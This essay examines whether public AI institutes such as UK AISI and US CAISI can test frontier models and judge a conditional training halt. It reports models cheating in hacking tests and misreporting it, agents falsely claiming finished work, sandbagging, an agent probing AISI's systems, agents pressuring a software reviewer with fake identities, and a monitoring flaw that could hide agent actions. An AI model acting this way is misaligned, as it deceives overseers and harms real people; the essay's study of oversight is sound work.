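Current tests sometimes overstate a model's ability, which could stop a harmless training run, and sometimes understate it, which could let a dangerous run continue.

Cheating makes scores too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in hacking tests. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task to get the answer by a shortcut. AISI doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone.

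Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and that model may have missed some.

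These are attempts, and AISI's staff read the records of its published tests to check that successful cheating hasn't inflated the results. As far as they know, it hasn't, so the scores are probably sound. But checking takes time, which an institute may not have if it must judge a model that is still being trained. Cheating has already caused a bigger problem for METR, significantly affecting its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

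The checks are hard to speed up. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

In one alarming incident in the study, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems. The run was useless for measuring hacking ability on the intended task, but it was good evidence of what the model was inclined to do, because nobody had told it to achieve its goal at all costs.

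Easy test conditions can also make scores too high. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. AISI had switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

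AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That description is reasonable for the models' general ability, because better tools or a bigger budget could have improved their performance. It is less convincing for the test as AISI designed it, because the models never had to get past the outer part of the network.

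Some critics think the whole approach overstates what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report from November 2026, which estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly the same chance of completing tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the models and tasks were different.

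Naam's objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour time horizon can do any 12-hour job. It is less reassuring about loss of control because, although an escape would probably be messy too, a model might need to succeed only once. OpenAI's success rate on those tasks had also doubled from 23% in March, so even the figures Naam prefers show rapid improvement.

Scores can be too low because the test limits tokens or uses a simple scaffold, or because the model refuses to do the task properly. In the RepliBench tests, some models said they had finished when they had done nothing, and others noticed that their surroundings were simulated and then refused to continue. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is now common enough in pre-release testing that evaluators can't assume a model will behave the same way after release.

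The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI found that models could do this when told to, but when it published the Trends Report, it had not caught any model doing so spontaneously during its tests. However, its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, so the lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring.

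Evidence about a model's inclinations is also harder to interpret when the model believes it is in a test, because someone could dismiss its bad behaviour as harmless play-acting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July 2026 security incident at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They advise against dismissing the behaviour this way, because the model often went ahead even when it said, if asked, that real people would be harmed.

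How much each kind of error matters depends on what the institute has to show. Cheating can do little harm to an inability argument, because a model that fails even when it tries to cheat is more likely to be unable to do the task. Weak elicitation and sandbagging, however, could make the argument fail. An institute that had to prove a model was dangerous would instead worry about cheating and unrealistic tests, since a developer could blame a high score on either.

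### When nobody can show inability

Once a model passes tests of all the skills it would need to escape, its developer can't argue that it is unable to do so. The developer has to argue instead that the model wouldn't try, or that something would stop it. A safety case sets out that argument and the evidence for each step.

In 2024, AISI wrote that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control, so ability tests were enough, but that much more capable models might need different evidence. It expected that evidence to include mathematical and conceptual arguments, experiments, failed attempts to break the safety measures, and information about how the company developing the model works.

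Suppose a developer wants to keep training a model that does well on all four parts of RepliBench. The developer might claim that the computers used for training would contain the model, that its monitoring would detect any escape attempt, and that staff would shut the model down in time. An institute could examine each claim. Its red team, a group whose job is to break safety measures, could attack the containment. The institute could also check whether the monitoring covers every training run, and hold unannounced drills to see how quickly staff respond.

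The value of such evidence depends on the details. AISI gives the example of a red team attacking the system that contains a model. A safety case based on this exercise has to specify the model's surroundings, the controls in place and any limits on what the red team may do. If the developer gives the red team only a day, or lets it try only a few kinds of attack, its failure is weak evidence that the system is safe.

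If a red team fails 300 independent times, the same calculation used for ten failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its success rate. Barten's example of an acceptable risk was 0.002% a year. How much risk to accept is a political choice, but testing alone could hardly ever show that the risk is that low. If each trial represented a year of operation, showing it with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 trials in which the red team never succeeded.

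A safety case can try to close this gap by combining several protections. If containment, monitoring and the staff's response each fail 1% of the time, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a model that is good enough at hacking to defeat the containment may also be able to defeat the monitoring, and staff can't respond to an alarm that never goes off. If defeating the containment always meant defeating the other two, the combined risk would be 1%, which is 10,000 times as high.

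OpenAI's incomplete monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in shows how a safety case could go wrong. One that relied on the monitoring could have been correct about how well it worked and still have missed the run that mattered. A good reviewer would have asked which runs the monitoring covered.

In 2024, AISI thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for loss of control in models much more advanced than those of the time. It planned to write partial ones, which it called sketches, so that others could look for flaws in them. Parts of the method have since come into use, for example in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two kinds of evidence that METR added to its ability tests when it assessed GPT-5 that year for the risk of catastrophic loss of control.

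METR used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model probably wasn't sandbagging. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, though it expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take a lot of work. Because the answers came from OpenAI, anyone relying on them would want to be able to check them against the company's records.

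## Do public institutes have the skill, access and security?

Public institutes, or at least the British one, are good at testing finished models. They see much less of models in training, which they would have to examine to judge whether training should halt. Their security is also in doubt. In July 2026, during testing by the UK institute, AI agents targeted real people on the open internet, and nobody noticed for up to three days.

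### Money, staff and models tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, which puts its annual budget at about £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it, nearly two years' funding at the current rate. In its annual report in July, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many as in May 2024, and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The number of models is probably higher by now, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the same figure in October 2025 in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

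CAISSI, the American institute, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, although most of the leading developers are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre tiny and reports that it has lost staff and stopped publishing its research. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). When the centre took on new voluntary evaluations that year, Cybersecurity Dive noted that nobody outside knew what testing standards it would use.

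The EU AI Office is harder to compare with them, since testing is only part of its work as a regulator. Its main advantage is its legal power to get information without a developer's permission.

Even AISI is small beside the companies it tests. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, as CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports. That may well be more people than AISI's entire technical staff. AISI would probably have to grow to reach the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues estimated a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU would need.

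More money may not be enough to staff the public institutes. METR, a private evaluator, has struggled to hire researchers despite raising money successfully, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR worries that the number of people able to evaluate these systems independently isn't growing fast enough. If that is right, a better-funded CAISI would take some of its new staff from AISI, METR and the developers' own safety teams.

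A small team can still find serious flaws. In July 2025, the American institute tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and found two new security vulnerabilities. The testers first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because other protections blocked them. But when the testers combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

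This is good evidence of skill in computer security, but loss of control raises other questions, which AISI has also studied. AISI's list of its publications (2026) includes tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research and whether they can break out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for running them. AISI has also tested how well the monitors that AI companies use internally withstand attack.

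### What each kind of access can show

What evaluators can conclude depends on how much the developer lets them see.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Send the public version of a model prompts and tasks | Success shows that the model has an ability. Failure may only mean that it refused. |
| Answers with safeguards off | Test the model without the filters that block dangerous requests, and perhaps read its reasoning | Failure is better evidence of inability, though the model may still be holding back. |
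| White-box | Examine the model's internals and training information, and perhaps retrain it | Evaluators can look for hidden abilities and signs of deception, with methods that are still immature. |
| White-box, plus the company's records and staff | Inspect code, monitoring and security procedures | Evaluators can check whether the safeguards work and which training runs they cover. |

Deeper access is most useful when a model does badly. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Evaluators who see only its answers can't tell whether it lacks the skill, refused some of the tasks or deliberately failed them. Turning off its safeguards would largely rule out refusals. If they then retrained it on a few worked examples and its score jumped to 70%, they would have good reason to think it could do the tasks all along.

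With at least some models, AISI can do more than send prompts and read the answers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers trust the institute to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

Private evaluators have had deeper access to a company. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They probably would not have found it by testing a model's answers. An institute would need similar access to judge a developer's safety case.

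### When institutes see a model

AISI usually tests leading models before release, but that is still too late to stop the training run that produced them. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In a partial exception, AISI published findings in November 2025 from tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, a version of the model saved before its launch. Developers save many such versions during training, so they could send an institute a new one every few weeks without much technical difficulty. But one snapshot isn't regular access during training, and AISI had no power to make Anthropic stop.

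AISI's work on companies' internal monitors is the closest it has publicly come to overseeing models that companies use only in-house. This oversight matters because a developer could use a model to speed up its own research without ever releasing it, and an institute that saw only models being prepared for release would miss the one most relevant to a halt.

The public can't easily check how complete AISI's access is. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had let the institute test their latest models before release, Narayan (2026) replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on models being tested.

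Public institutes can also lose voluntary access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although American testers had seen it. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says the request covered models the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

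By mid-October, the US government had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan then announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

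The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would make access compulsory, but each institute might still get deep access only to models from its own country. In that case, CAISI would run the most important tests of American models with an eighth of AISI's budget. AISI's money and experience would be of limited use unless the two institutes shared staff as well as results.

### The July 2026 incident

While comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

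In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. The agent also contacted other people directly. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

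The agents didn't break out of their sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. Pinsent Masons notes from AISI's technical report that nobody had told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task's limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

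Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The number of runs with unauthorised actions was therefore:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The 21% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, and AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive.

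The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI published its account on 4 August. It also planned an outside review by METR and began checking past evaluations for behaviour it had missed. The record of those evaluations contains close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

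One reading is that the institute lost control of its own test. Country News called the safeguards around such testing lax, and AISI concedes much of the criticism. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough".

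AISI had some warning that agents might look beyond their task. In April, it published an experiment in which an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. AISI also seems to have been lucky in July, because the agent's own use of Tor set off the alarm, and a less conspicuous agent might have carried on for longer.

The other reading is that AISI found the problem, stopped it and disclosed it publicly, explaining its mistakes in enough detail for other evaluators to avoid them. Its mistakes were not unusual either. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and blamed a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) describes another incident at Irregular, a private firm that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular's simulation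 was supposed to be offline but wasn't, and a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match a fictional target.

Both readings are fair. AISI planned the test badly but responded well, and it was more open than a body worried about its reputation might have been. The incident is a good reason to require better containment before giving AISI more dangerous models. Developers and private verifiers have made similar mistakes, so it gives little reason to prefer them.

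AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it fixed the problems. By 1 October, with help from the NCSC, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It could then resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident also informed what AISI tests for. In September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

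The pause lasted about two months. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 40% in two months (2^(2/4) ≈ 1.4). A treaty would have to specify whether training could continue while the judge could not run its tests. A second institute that could take over would make that problem much smaller.

### Deeper access gives thieves more to steal

The agents in the July incident didn't attack AISI's internal systems. But an institute that held the weights of unreleased models, or detailed notes on how to get around their safeguards, would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services and criminals.

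Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill using public models. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) examined these risks in a report that Google supported. Co-author Louise Marie Hurel says in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* that the dangers of giving evaluators access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". These dangers include leaks of trade secrets and tampering with the model. The concern is reasonable, even though Google has an interest in limiting what outsiders can see.

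Institute staff could work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI, using company devices that stayed in the building. But the developer would then control the machines used to test its model, so the institute would need a way to confirm that it was testing the right version and that nobody had altered the results.

This arrangement also wouldn't fully reassure companies, some of which worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. A public institute could reduce the risk by restricting where its staff may work after they leave, but this would make recruitment even harder.

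### Judging a system that nobody fully understands

Even an institute with enough staff, full access and good security might not understand what it was judging. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the system, and that this assumption becomes less true as AI systems become more capable.

The paper compares six arrangements for governing AI, one of which covers software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders can't check how the software makes its predictions because the maker keeps the method secret, but a court could order the company to disclose it. Anyone with statistical training could then examine it. But evaluators could have all the weights and training logs of one of the most advanced models and still not know why it behaves as it does. The model might also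 recognise the test and change its behaviour.

Rost's ratings of the six arrangements are one person's judgement. Rost also acknowledges that the paper can't establish whether oversight is weaker for advanced AI because the systems are more capable or because the institutions are less developed. Still, the concern is harder to dismiss because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-deployment tests, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

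Developers have the same problem. After the security incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched its training process to explain some biased reasoning by Mythos 5 but couldn't identify a single cause. A developer can look in places that an institute can't, but it may not understand what it finds. The gap in understanding is therefore a weak argument for letting developers judge themselves and a better one for fixed limits like MIRI's.

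Evaluators can use AI to narrow the gap. AISI investigated the July incident by combining automated scans of the agents' transcripts with expert review. People couldn't do this work alone at the scale required, because reading four million messages at 30 seconds each would take one person roughly 20 years of full-time work. AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

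However, the best AI tools come from the companies whose models the institute would judge, and a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it monitors. An institute could use models from several developers and plant known faults to test whether the models detect them. That would reveal an unreliable monitor, but only for the kinds of fault the testers had thought of.

An institute would need to understand less about the model if developers had to prove that continuing was safe. It would have to find a flaw in the developer's argument rather than explain everything the model did, just as a mathematician can reject a proof because of one bad step without being able to prove the theorem. If nobody at the institute could follow the argument, the developer would not have made its case.

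Under that rule, an institute that knew too little would stop too many training runs. If models kept getting harder to understand, every developer might eventually fail, and the conditional halt would become something close to MIRI's ban. Supporters of the treaty might accept that result, since nobody could then show that training was safe. But a developer could fairly object if its argument was sound but the institute's staff weren't skilled enough to recognize that. So the institute would need to be highly skilled even if developers bore the burden of proof.

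## Are public institutes independent of companies and of politicians?

Public institutes have one important kind of independence from companies, since nobody at an institute earns more when a model passes. But an institute may still have other reasons to avoid an unwelcome verdict. It may need developers' permission to see their models, and it may hire its experts from those developers. It also gets its money and instructions from politicians, who may want their country's AI companies to win.

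The profit motive pushes a judge only towards letting training continue, but political pressure can push either way. A government might want its institute to be lenient with a national champion, or harsh with a foreign developer or a domestic one it has quarrelled with.

### Four kinds of dependence

Developers can deny access to an institute that relies on their goodwill. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI four weeks after AISI's report on the July incident, which reflected badly on an earlier Anthropic model. This probably wasn't retaliation, because AISI wrote in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. But staff who can't be sure whether a critical report will lose them access might soften the next one without being asked.

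The British government had to lobby to keep its access, whereas tax inspectors can see a company's accounts without lobbying. Narayan, the AI minister, described weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including the King's gathering of AI developers at a Scottish country house.

Developers can also be an institute's political allies. OpenAI has called for the American centre to get more resources and responsibilities, and it talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI may sincerely want competent testing. But if the centre's strongest supporters are the companies it tests, it could lose their support when it calls for a halt, which is when it would need that support most.

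Staff also link institutes to companies, though less visibly. Most people who can test the leading models learned how at the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. People also move the other way. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI and then became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Ball wasn't a tester, but testers could make the same move, and someone hoping for a job at a developer has a reason not to stop its largest training run. But former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be, so an institute that refused to hire them would be more independent but less able to do its job.

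Private verifiers such as METR have both of these problems too. What sets a public institute apart is its dependence on politicians.

The American centre depends on politicians for its tasks and its money. No law sets out those tasks, so an administration can change them at will. The centre's usual funding is $10 million, which a loan from a federal technology fund raises to about $15 million for 2026. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted to authorise considerably more, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million.

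The centre still depends on a government that wants its own industry to succeed. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, none of which was loss of control. The first was to support the spread of AI through the American economy, and the second was to shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. The others were competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. According to its NIST page, the centre's current remit also includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

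### Has the wish to win affected the results?

The centre's reports on Chinese models are a good place to look for bias, because the US government has a strong interest in the results. In 2025, the centre tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates".

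A later report, from May 2026, is easier to check against other evidence. In it, the centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda. AISI, according to NDTV, found the gap narrowing, with leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

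But the centre's next report does not fit the theory that it was shading its results to please the White House, because the report was more favourable to Chinese AI. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December and about as good at hacking as one from February. Those gaps of roughly six and four months were both smaller than the eight months CAISI had reported in May. It also judged that GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

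So the measurements may well be sound. There are clearer signs of pressure in the choice of which measurements to make public and who is allowed to run the centre.

### The American centre in 2026

In April, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days. Accounts of why differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Other reports say he was dismissed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

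Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. It is reasonable to worry about a director who has just left a company he would have to judge, but the same worry would apply to someone from OpenAI, and the usual remedy is to recuse him from that company's cases. If the Post is right, a dispute with one developer determined who would lead the body that tests all of them.

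Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. In May, the centre took down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times reports that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order.

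The instruction covered the centre's assessments in general, not just those of hacking ability, where secrecy can be sensible because a detailed report might help an attacker. Some administration officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican Party, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

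The ban had exceptions. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July. Six days later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Both reports appear careful, and the second lists ways in which the simulation was easier than a real network. But if an institute may publish findings about foreign models and not domestic ones, the public gets a misleading picture even when every report is accurate.

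Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. Most of his letter concerns Chinese models. He particularly objected that the centre had stopped publishing findings on their propaganda and censorship, which suggests that even the permitted reports were restricted in content. He also wrote that the White House had ousted Fall, which Commerce disputes.

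Supervision of the staff changed next. On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

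Most of this rests on anonymous sources, and none of them alleges that anyone changed a test result. The administration wouldn't have needed to change one if it could keep the institute's conclusions private. Even when an institute runs an honest test and reaches the right conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on it if they never see it.

### Would it help to be closer to the president?

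Some people think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the centre had little influence when it was further from the White House. According to Transformer's July article, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These decisions are the closest the US government has come to holding back a model on safety grounds, and the centre had only a marginal role in both.

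The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. Testers who report to the White House might at least be heard in such a struggle.

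The centre is less certain to get more money, because Congress sets its regular budget. Any influence it gained this way would depend on staying in favour. If it recommended halting a run at a company the president liked, the officials who had included it in their discussions could exclude it again.

Halts that the White House would welcome also pose a problem. If the centre correctly found that an Anthropic model was too close to loss of control, many people would suspect a political motive after the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the dismissal of Burns, and Anthropic's lawyers would certainly raise it. A finding against a company the White House favoured would be more convincing, because the testers would have had good reason to avoid it.

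### The British institute

AISI has had a much easier time, but it has no statute to protect it, so ministers can change its remit just by announcing the change.

Ministers narrowed the focus of the UK's AI institute in February 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded it, had wanted it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, told a conference in Munich that the institute would concentrate on security and crime, and his department said it would no longer focus on bias or free speech. Ministers informed Parliament ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*.

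This may have been a reasonable choice of priorities, and it hasn't stopped AISI from studying self-copying and sabotage. But a future minister could drop work on loss of control in the same way. On the day of the Munich speech, according to DSIT, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow, so the department responsible for testing the company's models was also seeking its help.

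A planned AI bill would have given the institute some protection by making it an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Ministers fund such bodies but don't run them from day to day. The July 2026 reorganisation instead moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, nearer to the prime minister. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

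In Britain, closeness to power does seem to go with influence. According to Transformer, AISI has more say across government than its American counterpart, though neither has regulatory powers. It isn't clear that closeness caused AISI's influence, because it was well funded and respected before it moved. The more important difference is that AISI still publishes findings that embarrass the companies it tests, and in August it published some that embarrassed AISI itself. This is good evidence that it is independent in practice, but that independence depends on ministers continuing to allow it.

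Britain also has less reason to protect a national champion, since none of the major developers is British. The government does want to promote the industry, and in April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). AISI was part of her department at the time (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But halting an American company's training run would do little direct damage to those British companies.

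Britain is less conflicted because the companies are foreign, but this also makes it weaker. It has to rely on those companies for access, and their own government can get in the way, as the White House reportedly did in September. The British government's new plans in October did not change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contain no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers".

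### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Other industries have more experience with auditors who depend on the companies they audit. The best experimental evidence is still the study of Indian factories by Duflo and colleagues. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors tended to report pollution just under the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported far fewer false passes once the factories no longer chose or paid them and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Pollution fell under the new rules, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

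The lesson also applies well to institutes that depend on developers. A company that can refuse to let an institute test its next model has a milder version of the factory owner's power to hire a more agreeable auditor. Taking that power away should make the institute's verdicts more honest.

The Gujarat approach carries over less well to AI in two respects. The second team in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant, but two competent institutes might honestly disagree about how close a model is to loss of control. Random assignment is also harder with a handful of leading developers, because the same few evaluators would meet the same companies repeatedly.

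The experiment also couldn't test how pressure from politicians affects auditors, because both groups of factories were under the same state government.

### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a statute, the power to ground aircraft and decades of experience, all of which AI institutes lack, but it still left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them.

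The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software reacted to false sensor readings, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work delegated by the FAA perceived undue pressure.

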